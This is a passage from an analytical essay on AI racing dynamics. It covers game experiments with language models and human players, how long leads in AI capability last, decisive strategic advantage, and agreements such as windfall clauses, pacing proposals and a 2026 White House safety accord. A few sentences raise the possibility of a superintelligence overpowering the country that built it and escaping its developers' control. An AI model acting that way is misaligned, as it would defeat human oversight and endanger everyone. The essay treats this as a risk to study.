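|---|---|---|---|
| **Evolutionary model** | 99 | 98 | 2 |
| **People** | 64 | 56 | 56 |
| **GPT-5-nano** | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| **GPT-5.4-nano** | 58 | 50 | 57 |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 100 | 72 | 54 |
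| **Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite** | 100 | 80 | 70 |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 84 | 71 | 63 |

Claude Opus 5, which isn't in the table, responded to risk much more sharply. It played Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when the maximum risk was high. Under the payoffs above, both choices are best for the pair. Playing against a copy may have helped, since two copies are likely to make the same choice.

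People also differed from each other far more than repeated runs of one model did. Pham and colleagues sorted the opening rounds into eleven common patterns of play. Human players showed all eleven, while every Claude Opus 5 run fell into one of two. The models also differed from one another in how they reacted to a race. The best predictor of a player's next move was the rival's last move for people and Claude Sonnet 5, the gap between the players for GPT-5-nano, and the level of risk for two of the Gemini models.

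Pham and colleagues ran races with three to five players using only the two OpenAI models. Unsafe play didn't rise steadily with the number of players, although most of the theoretical models suggest it should. The payoffs in each round also changed with the number of players, so this isn't a clean test.

I wouldn't read these percentages as measures of how cautious each model is, because describing a model's company as run by a risk-lover instead of a very cautious person raised the model's Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. We also don't know how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this thoroughly only on a small older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which wasn't one of the seven. It could nearly always recall the rules, but it correctly updated the state of the race after a move only 22 percent of the time.

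### Only the winner can suffer a setback

In both versions of this race, the loser keeps its small payments however reckless either side has been. This makes losing on purpose attractive when the risk is high. For example, if the maximum risk is 90 percent and both you and your rival always play Unsafe, you tie and expect to earn about 7. If you instead play Safe once and Unsafe from then on, you finish half a step behind, face no setback and expect to earn about 17.

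Coming second would not protect anyone from an AI catastrophe. If the winner's setback ruined both players, you would keep that 17 only one time in ten, so it would be worth less than 2 on average. The experiments therefore test how players weigh the prize against the risk of a private loss, and leave out the hazard externality. Both papers acknowledge that they don't model collective harm.

Making the setback shared could make players more cautious or less. They would have less reason to let a reckless rival win, which might lead them to race harder or to hold back together. Part of the danger from their own Unsafe moves would also fall on someone else, so they might worry about it less. We can't tell from the climate games which effect would be stronger, because those games have a shared loss but no prize for getting ahead.

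## Whether being first in AI wins anything lasting

Premise 3 of the argument is that AI developers face a winner-take-all prize, or believe they do. Even a mistaken belief can start a race, but that belief may change once people learn how long leads last and what a lead allows a developer to do.

### What developers and governments think they can win

In April 2023 the news site TechCrunch obtained documents that Anthropic had prepared for investors. According to Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI*, the company hoped to raise as much as $5 billion over two years and planned to spend $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the best then available. Anthropic predicted in the documents that companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". This is close to a winner-take-all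 prize, although it allows for several winners, and "anyone" may have meant newcomers rather than established rivals. Anthropic was also trying to raise money, and investors pay more for a stake in a company if they expect its lead to last.

Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and, according to Karpf (2026) in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is advertising a "total addressable market" of $30 trillion. This is what a company could earn if it sold to every possible customer, so the figure shows how much Anthropic thinks is at stake but not how many companies will share that market.

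The American government also describes AI as a race. In its *AI Action Plan* of July 2025, titled "Winning the Race", the White House said the United States was competing for "global dominance". But it tied the rewards to size rather than to being first, since it expected whoever had the largest AI "ecosystem" to set global standards and reap broad economic and security benefits.

In a passage that Asia Times quotes, the plan also compares AI with the space race. The Soviet Union put the first satellite into orbit in 1957 and the first person in 1961, but the United States won the race to the Moon in 1969. In *Beyond the Space Race*, Max Scott, a former American diplomat, doubts that the comparison works. The Moon landing was a clear finish line, but nobody agrees on what would count as AGI, so Scott thinks it may arrive too gradually for anyone to name a winner.

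Other American officials do want to get there first, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung, gives several examples. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Donald Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

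In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei (2026) defines "powerful AI" as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He worries that each generation of AI will help build the next, so the leader could widen its lead until nobody can catch up. In June, he suggested in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

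Amodei (2026) seems to believe that being first in AI wins a decisive prize for countries but not for companies. His main concern in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* is that China might win, and he insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first. But he also reports that Anthropic has several times given up revenue, or large parts of its commercial lead, for the sake of its mission. A company would probably not do that if it expected to lose everything by falling a month behind.

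There is less evidence that China's leaders believe in such a prize. Rendall and his co-authors conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Its government did set a competitive goal in 2017, when it announced that it wanted the country to be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. But its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets for how widely people and businesses should use AI, and none for reaching AGI.

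Chinese companies also let anyone download many of their best models. This would be odd if they were about to win everything, but it makes sense for a company that is behind and wants to undercut the leader's prices. If Chinese leaders do change their minds, American talk of dominance may be one of the reasons.

### How long a lead lasts in the market

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score for each AI model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. These models each had the highest score in its data when they came out:

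| Released | Model | Company | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **7 August 2025** | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.0 |
| **18 November 2025** | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 153.5 |
| **11 December 2025** | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 154.2 |
| **5 February 2026** | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 155.9 |
| **19 February 2026** | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 156.6 |
| **5 March 2026** | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 157.7 |
| **23 April 2026** | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 159.4 |

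Google held first place for 23 days in 2025 and for two weeks in 2026. Even this may exaggerate how much the lead changed hands, because the margin of error on each score covers about ten points, so every model in the table was roughly level with the one before it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came out on the same day as GPT-5.3 Codex and scored only 0.6 points lower.

The top companies were still close in the autumn. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in October that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 166, was closer to the top than any Google model had been since February. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

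Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are not far behind the leading models, though estimates of the gap vary with the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several of Epoch's own results, including one from a test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture. *How far behind are open models?* compares tests whose questions are secret with public ones. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses an index from the company Artificial Analysis.

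| Measure | How far open models trail |
|---|---|
| **Artificial Analysis index, June 2026** | 2 to 3.5 months |
| **Epoch's general index, since January 2026** | 4 months |
| **Public tests** | 4 to 6 months |
| **Epoch's cybersecurity index, October 2026** | 6 to 7 months |
| **Epoch's furniture test, September 2026** | 7 months |
| **Private tests** | 8 to 10 months |

The gap is about twice as large on private tests as on public ones, possibly because developers train their models, deliberately or not, on questions they can find online. The longer estimates are therefore probably more accurate for new kinds of work.

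In Gan's model, a lab that arrives a year before two evenly matched rivals wins the prize 55 percent of the time. If we apply the model to these leads, four months would raise the lab's chance of winning from 33 to 40 percent, and ten months would raise it to 51 percent. Either lead would be valuable, but the lab would still lose about half the time or more.

Prices also fall quickly. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given test score drops about 13-fold a year. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes this as faster than for any other transformative technology in history. At that rate, work that costs $100 today will cost less than $8 in a year. In one of Epoch's examples, the cost of scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. A company can stay profitable if its own costs fall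 as fast as prices do. But it can't rely for long on the model that gave it the lead, because customers will soon be able to buy the same ability for much less.

OpenAI's experience suggests that being first doesn't secure the market either. It launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and made it a household name, but by May 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) was describing the company as "playing catch-up" to Anthropic.

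Anthropic may have the same problem now. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, put its annualized sales in August at more than $65 billion. They think two Chinese open models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and other tasks that earned Anthropic this money. They call OpenAI and Anthropic a duopoly facing growing competition. Fireworks, which runs open models for customers, was processing twice as much text a day as OpenAI had been processing for software developers at the end of March. If cheap open models stay nearly as good as the best ones, developers may be unable to charge much more than it costs to run their models.

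Investors could value an AI company highly whether they expect one winner or several. OpenAI said in March that it was heading for a valuation of $852 billion. An investor might reach that figure by expecting OpenAI to be one of several successful companies, or by giving it a one-in-ten chance of becoming a monopoly worth $8.5 trillion. As in Tullock's contest, a share of the prize can be worth the same as a chance of winning all of it.

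### What could still lock in a leader

One reason to expect leads to last longer in future is the cost of computing power. If each generation of models costs several times as much to train as the last, only companies that earned a lot from the previous generation may be able to afford the next. Anthropic's 2023 pitch seems to have relied on a similar argument. So far the cost has kept out most newcomers, but not all. Moonshot, a Chinese company founded in 2023, released a free model in April 2026 that scored 151.6 on Epoch's index, slightly more than GPT-5 had scored the previous August. High costs are also more likely to leave a market with a few large companies than with one, as they have in aircraft manufacturing.

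User data could help a leader too. A company learns where its model fails from users' corrections and complaints, and a better model attracts more users. But ChatGPT had a long head start in collecting such data, and OpenAI still lost its commercial lead. Data on how professionals use AI for long tasks may be more valuable than data from ordinary conversations, in which case Anthropic could benefit from its popularity with programmers.

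The third possible reason is that customers may find it hard to leave. A programmer can often switch to another company's model by changing a few lines of code. A hospital that has connected an AI agent to its records, tested it and trained its staff to use it would find switching much more expensive. These costs should grow as people give AI more to do.

AI lacks one strong source of lock-in, however. People join a social network because their friends are on it, so a network that gets ahead tends to stay ahead, but a chatbot doesn't become much more useful to you when your neighbour uses it.

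Leads could also last longer if the leaders became harder to copy. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates what Chinese developers can do with their own chips, researchers and data from what they get from the United States. The second group includes smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training a model on a better model's answers). Stewart reports that Epoch's trade data suggest smugglers moved about $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia alone.

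The measured gaps depend partly on what the leaders choose to sell. A lab that kept its best model to itself would lose revenue, but its rivals could not train on the model's answers. The gap of about four months may therefore understate how far ahead a secretive developer could get.

### How a lead of months could become decisive

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to give its holder lasting dominance over all rivals. Few people think that any existing AI model gives its owner such an advantage. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that a future model will, because AI that can do AI research will speed up its own improvement. He expects hundreds of millions of automated researchers to compress a decade of progress into a year or less. A lead of a year or two could then be as decisive as America's advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War.

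The argument doesn't require the leader's head start to grow. Suppose two developers follow the same path, one four months behind the other. If the ability of their systems doubles every year, the leader's system is 1.26 times as capable as the follower's. If ability doubles every month, it is 16 times as capable.

If a decade's worth of progress takes one year, a four-month lead equals 40 months of progress at the old pace. That is more than the three years that Amodei thinks would leave one side fighting with swords, assuming he means three years at roughly today's pace.

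This advantage would be temporary. Four months later, the follower would have everything the leader has now, and once progress slowed again the two would be nearly level. To keep its lead, the leader would have to use those four months to stop the follower from catching up, for example by disabling its computers or defeating its armed forces.

The lead could also grow if the leader moved faster along the path. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a comparable Chinese one. He thinks this might make the American lab's research only 1.9 times as fast at the same level of AI, because many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.

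Suppose the American lab needs 12 months to get from automated research to superintelligence. A Chinese lab that starts four months later and takes 1.9 times as long would arrive almost 15 months behind. The American lab's four-month lead would nearly quadruple without any attack on the Chinese lab.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that AI progress has sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. This is one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down.

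Epoch's index fits his account. The highest score rose by about 1.1 points a month from August 2025 to April 2026, and by about 2.2 points a month from then to early November. A point may not measure the same amount of ability at different levels, but Epoch also found that Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher than the earlier trend predicted.

Other evidence is less favourable to Aschenbrenner. Epoch tested whether six models could do 11 realistic tasks from its own staff's work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and concluded "not yet". If faster progress were already making small leads decisive, the gap between the top companies should have been growing, but in October, after several months of the acceleration Amodei describes, they were nearly level. Anthropic's record score in November could be the start of a larger gap or another temporary lead, and these scores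 exclude models that companies have not released.

Many AI researchers think something like this could happen. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and his co-authors cite, more than half of participants saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times as fast within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. But much faster progress for everyone would not necessarily give one country control over the others.

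### From a better model to lasting power

Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) argues in CSET's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition* (2026) that developing and deploying the best AI is not enough to secure lasting power. The AI must also give its owner an advantage in some particular activity, and the owner needs a plan for turning that advantage into a victory despite rivals' resistance.

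Lohn expects AI to be decisive in some activities but to make little difference, or even do harm, in others. Countermeasures and shortages of things other than AI will limit the number of decisive cases, and the lead in AI may be "too small and fleeting" to produce many.

Amodei fears that a Chinese lead would let China dominate democracies militarily with AI-driven drones. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, replies that a country would still have to find the minerals, build the factories, train the engineers and move the drones to the battlefield. China could lead in robotics while the United States led in military software, so he wants anyone who warns of a Chinese lead to specify what China would lead in, by how much and for how long.

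A lead of four months might be too short for any of this, even if it were worth 40 months of ordinary research. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), expect people and organisations to set the pace at which AI changes the world. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume this would lead to superintelligence. If they are right, a leader could have designs for much better weapons and still be waiting for its factories to build them when the follower caught up.

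Aschenbrenner's side answers that a cyberattack needs no factories, and that a superintelligence might find ways to build things much faster than people can. Nobody can rule this out, since nobody has seen a superintelligence. But the argument then depends heavily on superintelligence, its most speculative part, because AI that was only as good as the best human engineers would still be held up by the supply of steel and concrete.

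Nuclear weapons are another obstacle, because a country that could destroy its rival's cities in response to an attack would be hard to dominate. The leader would have to neutralise those weapons first. Rendall and his co-authors cite some analysts who worry that AI could find and destroy submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make a perfect missile defence possible. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures could frustrate such efforts, even if a superintelligence directed them. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question whether winning the race would let the winner dominate the losers completely.

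Theft might also erase the lead. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" as long as China could steal a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or learn the methods behind it. Theft matters more for a decisive advantage than for ordinary business. In the example above, the American lab was almost 15 months ahead when it reached superintelligence. If a spy then copied the weights, the Chinese lab would have the same model overnight, though less computing power to run it on.

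Katzke and Futerman warned that a rival might also start a war to stop the project. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. Such a prize would be dangerous to pursue, because the more decisive it looked, the more those behind would risk to stop anyone from winning it.

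Katzke and Futerman also warn that a superintelligence might overpower the country that built it. Being first would then have a lasting effect, but no country would win the prize.

Parrack thinks America's more reliable advantage is its computing power. He estimates that it has nine times as much for AI as China does. Bogaart and colleagues give a slightly smaller ratio, reporting that the United States has received 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10 percent.

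Even if the United States and China had equally good models, the United States could run about nine times as many copies. If China put half of its computing power into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left for everything else. This advantage would last for years rather than months, but it comes from buying chips and restricting their export, not from finishing a model first.

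### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years. It tested the first in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan in August. The Soviet Union tested its first on 29 August 1949.

American officials had expected the monopoly to last longer. In July 1949 the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. Espionage was one reason it came so much sooner. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the American bomb, gave its design to the Soviets, whose first bomb was close to a copy. The Soviets also knew that a bomb could work and was therefore worth the effort, which the Americans had not known when they started.

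The United States couldn't dictate to the Soviet Union even when it was the only country with atomic bombs. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948 with Soviet backing, and in June the Soviets blocked the land routes to West Berlin. The United States moved bombers to Britain but supplied the city by air instead of attacking, and the blockade lasted almost a year. The Soviets also rejected an American plan to put atomic energy under international control.

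One reason is that the Americans had only 13 bombs in 1947. These could have done terrible damage, but they probably could not have defeated a country the size of the Soviet Union, whose army could have overrun much of Western Europe in response. The other reason is that the government did not want to start another war, though some people thought it should at least threaten one. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested using the threat of war to make Moscow accept international control.

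By 1950 the United States had about 300 nuclear bombs and the Soviet Union about five. In 1960 the United States still had more than ten times as many. This advantage came from factories and lasted much longer than the American monopoly on the bomb, just as Parrack expects America's advantage in computing power to outlast its lead in research. But it did not bring dominance either: during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American leaders could not be sure of destroying every Soviet weapon before one reached an American city.

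A large surplus may matter more in AI than in nuclear weapons. A few surviving bombs are enough to deter an attack, so thousands more add little, but nine times as many AI workers can do roughly nine times as much work.

The history of the American atomic monopoly counts against the idea that a lead of a few years automatically becomes permanent. By Amodei's comparison, a country with the bomb facing one without it should have been nearly as safe as the Marines. But this is only one case, and it differs from Aschenbrenner's in an important way, because an atomic bomb didn't help anyone design the next one and so the American lead did not compound. If each year of the monopoly had also brought a decade of progress in every other weapon, the United States might have been able to disarm the Soviet Union by 1949. Whether it would have done so is uncertain, and another country's leaders might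 have chosen differently.

### How AI scores on the four properties

The answer to whether AI offers a winner-take-all prize depends on which prize we mean. This table uses the same four properties as the one for fishing, oil and patents:

| | Rival | Indivisible | Goes to the first to arrive | Durable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Revenue from AI** | Partly | No | Only weakly | Not so far |
| **A national lead in computing power** | Partly | No | No | For years |
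| **Decisive strategic advantage** | Yes | Yes | Only if the leader acts in time | Yes, by definition |

AI companies compete only partly for the same revenue. When Anthropic wins a customer from OpenAI, OpenAI loses the sale, but the market is growing fast enough for both to earn more each year. Several companies already share the market, so it is not winner-take-all. Arriving first brings extra income for a few months, as it did for OpenAI with ChatGPT, until rivals catch up and prices fall. This looks more like the halibut season than a gold medal, because a fast boat caught more fish but had to compete again the next year.

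Computing power is partly rival because the world can make only so many advanced chips in a year, and a chip that goes to an American data centre can't also go to a Chinese one. But countries can hold any share of the total, and a country gets more by spending more, not by being first to reach some level of AI.

Only a decisive strategic advantage fits Aschenbrenner's description. It is rival and indivisible because two countries can't each dominate the other, and durable because a lead that did not last would not be decisive. These answers follow from the definition, so they aren't evidence that AI can provide such an advantage. The answer in the third column depends on the facts. A developer would win the prize by arriving first only if AI research sped up enough to make a few months' lead enormous, and the developer kept its secrets, kept control of its AI and used its advantage before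 anyone could respond.

Even a government that doubts all this might race. Suppose it sees a 5 percent chance that AI will allow the winner to dominate everyone else, and its leaders value this outcome at 100 times the ordinary economic benefits of being ahead. The expected value of dominance is five times that of the ordinary benefits. In Tullock's contest, effort rises in proportion to the value of the prize, so this government would put six times as much effort into racing as one that was sure dominance was impossible. Evidence that leads usually last a few months would not reduce that effort unless it also lowered the 5 percent estimate.

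## Whether the prize can be divided

Governments can divide emissions cuts in almost any way, such as by giving each country a quota, letting countries trade permits, or paying a poor country to cut more than its share. If the prize in AI is dominance over everyone else, it is harder to see what a share of it would be. Developers might therefore race because they have nothing to offer each other in return for stopping. Political scientists have long debated a similar explanation of why countries go to war.

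### Why a winner's promise may be worthless

Suppose two countries claim an island worth 100 to each of them. Country A would win a war over it 60 percent of the time, and fighting would cost each side 10. A therefore expects 50 from a war and B expects 30, so both would do better to divide the island peacefully, with A getting between 50 and 70. In "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), James Fearon gave three possible reasons why countries fight anyway. They may misjudge each other's strength, because each has an interest in bluffing. They may not trust each other to keep an agreement. Or they may want something indivisible, like a holy site that neither will share. Fearon found indivisibility the least convincing, because a country that gives up one thing can usually get money or concessions for it.

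Robert Powell went further in "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006), arguing that even if nobody could split the island, the countries could draw lots for it, with A having a 60 percent chance of winning. A would then expect 60 and B 40, compared with 50 and 30 from war. But whoever lost the draw would have nothing, and so would expect to gain by fighting. In Powell's account, the countries fail to settle because neither can bind itself to accept the result.

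This problem is worst when one side is about to become much stronger. Suppose A and B are equally strong today, so each expects 40 from a war, but next year A would have a 90 percent chance of winning. A offers to keep the peace and give B 45 percent of the island next year, which would leave both better off than fighting now. But next year A could expect 80 from fighting and only 55 from keeping its word. B foresees this, so it attacks while it still has an even chance.

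A developer that had won a decisive strategic advantage would be in the position A reaches next year. It could easily divide most of its gains, such as money, new medicines and the use of its AI, but nobody could force it to. Its rivals can foresee this, which gives them a reason to race, steal its methods or sabotage its data centres while they still can.

The winner might share the prize anyway. If AI made it immensely rich, it could give away most of its wealth and hardly miss it. But its rivals would have to count on this generosity before the race was over, and a government that cares about its independence may not want to depend on another's goodwill, even if it would be well off.

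Powell's problem is much milder if developers are competing only for revenue, because a company that signs a contract to share its profits remains weaker than the government that enforces it. The problem is also milder for agreements to cut emissions. A country that breaks its promise saves some money, but it doesn't become strong enough to ignore other countries, and they can withhold next year's payment.

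### Pledging the profits in advance

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, under which AI developers would promise to give a large part of any extremely large profits to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds this promise to the race-to-the-precipice model. Suppose every firm pledges a share τ of the prize, and values each donated dollar at v times a dollar it keeps. The firms then behave as if enmity (e), the gap between winning and losing, had fallen to

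e(1 − τ) ÷ (1 − τ + τv).

The numerator shrinks because firms value a donation equally whoever makes it, so winning matters less. The denominator also shrinks, because a firm that has to give away part of its winnings values a safe win less and so has less to lose from a disaster. As long as v is above zero, meaning that firms prefer the donations to a disaster, the numerator shrinks faster and the race becomes safer.

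Firms also have to want to join. This table gives the results for two firms with µ = 1 and e = 1, which decide on the pledge before they know who is stronger but learn each other's capabilities before choosing their safety levels:

| Share pledged | Value of a donated dollar to the firms | Risk of disaster | Expected payoff to each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | – | 67% | 0.17 |
| **Half** | 80 cents | 45% | 0.36 |
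| **Half** | 20 cents | 60% | 0.14 |
| **All** | 80 cents | 0% | 0.80 |
| **All** | 20 cents | 0% | 0.20 |

Firms that care little about the donations would reject a pledge of half the prize, because it costs them more than the extra safety is worth. But they would accept a pledge of the whole prize, which ends the race. Firms gain from pledging everything if a donated dollar is worth more to them than their expected payoff without the clause, which is 17 cents here. In a safer race, with µ = 2, e = 0.5 and a 23 percent risk, a donated dollar would have to be worth at least 58 cents to them. Firms are therefore more willing to join when the race is more dangerous.

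A firm that already knows it is ahead may still want to join. For example, suppose the leader has a capability of 0.7 and the follower 0.5, e is 0.5, and both value a donated dollar at 50 cents. Without a clause, the leader can reach a safety level of only 0.4, so the expected payoffs are 0.4 for the leader and 0.2 for the follower. If both pledge three-quarters of the prize, the leader can take full precautions, and the payoffs rise to 0.625 and 0.5. A leader has nothing to gain only if it is so far ahead that it would take full precautions anyway.

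*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* infers from results like these that firms would rarely want to abandon an early pledge once they learned who was ahead, and calls the clause highly credible. But this inference covers only the period before somebody wins. Once the leader's AI works, the leader gets 0.625 by honouring the pledge and 1 by breaking it. The paper concedes that a winner might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings, and replies that firms have a strong incentive to find a way to bind themselves, but B's neighbour had the same incentive and it didn't help. If the firms in the table think the winner is only 50 percent likely to keep a pledge to donate everything, they act as if the pledge were to donate half. With donated dollars worth 80 cents, the risk of disaster is then 45 percent instead of zero.

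The clause could also fail because outsiders would benefit from the extra safety without pledging anything. The paper therefore suggests that the clause should take effect only once every competitor has signed, but then a single foreign company could block it. If each of the two firms knows only its own capability, even slight rivalry keeps the risk above 33 percent, so only a pledge of the whole prize would remove the risk. The model also assumes that the winner can divide the prize and give it away, which is true of profits but not of dominance, because a company that gave away part of its dominance would no longer dominate.

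OpenAI once made a promise of this kind. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and said anything above the cap would go to its nonprofit parent. In 2025 it replaced the cap with ordinary shares, about a quarter of which went to the nonprofit. The new terms may turn out to be good for the nonprofit, but OpenAI was able to change them without being more powerful than a government, and before any windfall arrived.

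### Sharing before anyone has won

Powell's argument suggests that rivals should exchange whatever they can while they still need each other. OpenAI made a promise of this kind in its 2018 charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The follower makes this promise and would have to act on it before the race ended. The leader could then take full precautions, because the follower would no longer be threatening to overtake it.

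However, OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was close enough and had the right values, and nobody could force it to stop competing. It would also have to trust the winner afterwards. The promise is therefore easiest to keep towards a rival that OpenAI already trusts, which is also the kind of rival least likely to cause a desperate race.

In a joint project, the members build the AI together, so none of them has to rely on a winner to share it. Armstrong and colleagues recommended such mergers, which resemble putting a shared oil field under one operator. Unlike a share of the oil, though, the AI could help one member conquer the others. The country hosting the project could seize the computers, and any member could use what it had learned to start a faster project of its own. The members would therefore need joint control of the computers as well as a contract.

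Governments faced this difficulty in 1946, when the United States proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority. The Americans would give up their bombs only after a system of control was working. The Soviets wanted the bombs destroyed first, so each side was asking the other to act first and trust it to follow.

Governments later shared the benefits of nuclear technology more successfully. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries that renounced nuclear weapons got access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament. Suppliers provide reactors and fuel over many years, so they can stop if the recipient cheats. Disarmament depended on the nuclear powers giving up their advantage later, and more than fifty years on they still have their weapons.

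A similar bargain for AI might give countries medicines, the use of advanced models and a share of the revenue if they agreed not to build their own frontier systems. These benefits could continue for as long as the countries complied. But a country that feared domination would want something that protected it if the benefits stopped, such as its own chips or a copy of the best model's weights, and it could use either to re-enter the race.

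### Agreements on speed

Developers can avoid having to rely on a winner's promises, at least for a while, by agreeing that nobody will win yet. The strongest such agreement is a ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty that would postpone superintelligence until it can be made safe, potentially for decades.

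The "Pacing the Frontier" petition of July 2026 was much more modest. According to Fortune (2026), the signers wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop these tools, as quoted in The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks*, but didn't ask it to impose a slowdown. They signed as individuals, so no company had to do anything. Axios reported that Sam Altman told reporters OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

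The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) collects the objections that followed. Many critics said the signers were asking the government to stop work they could stop themselves. Others asked why China would wait if American labs slowed down. The second objection partly answers the first, because a lab that expects its rivals to keep going has less reason to stop. The second objection is also a reason to make the effort international, as the signers proposed, although that doesn't make China more likely to agree.

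Some people in the industry hope that labs will slow down before any treaty exists. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, quoted in Sloan's *Pacing consensus* (2026), expects voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace until there are shared safety standards. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm that is slightly ahead slows down until its rival catches up and then races again. If the rival races throughout, the firm ends up only about 1.5 percent worse off than if it had never slowed down. A firm that cares only about profit still won't accept this small loss unless it expects the rival to slow down too.

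Dario Amodei set out a fuller plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September. Amodei doesn't propose to halt training. He wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so. He thinks that a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

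- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to that of its employees, as banks sometimes do with supervisors.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, which it can do without falling behind. This is still useful, because labs can't agree to limit their speed unless they can check each other's. The limits themselves depend on other companies, and Amodei says some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. In a letter posted the same month by the New York State Assembly (2026), the signers expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, so they urged the labs to negotiate a pacing framework immediately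 and let third parties verify it.

A limit on speed also affects who stays ahead. If every lab slows down equally, the leader keeps its lead, and Amodei presents preserving the United States' lead as an advantage of coordinated pacing. China, or a lab in third place, might see this as a reason to refuse. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, by contrast, a leader that is not too far beyond the limits of safety research waits for the follower to catch up, and then both pace together. Followers should find this easier to accept, but the leader has to give up the advantage it has been racing for.

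### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of safety controls. Each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and use. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, an outside auditor should check it again, and an independent board committee should oversee everyone involved. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

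The accord creates no new legal requirements but leaves room for laws later. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

The companies did not agree to any limit on speed. Gan concludes that the accord would not slow the race in his model, because each lab would still gain as much as before from speeding up. The accord does address free-riding on safety, since every signatory promises to pay for controls that protect the others as well as itself. But a company that neglects these controls faces no penalty under the accord, and its rivals might never know, because companies need not publish their audit results. The outside auditors could become more important if governments later wanted someone to verify a speed limit.

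### What free-riding and racing each require of an agreement

If labs mainly free-ride, an agreement has to make contributing worthwhile every year, not just at the start, because a lab that publishes a safety method this year can keep the next one to itself. Governments could give some legal protection to labs that report accidents promptly, or buy only from companies that share their safety research. Labs could also run a shared incident database that only contributors may use. These rewards would discourage free-riding, as the tariff does in a climate club.

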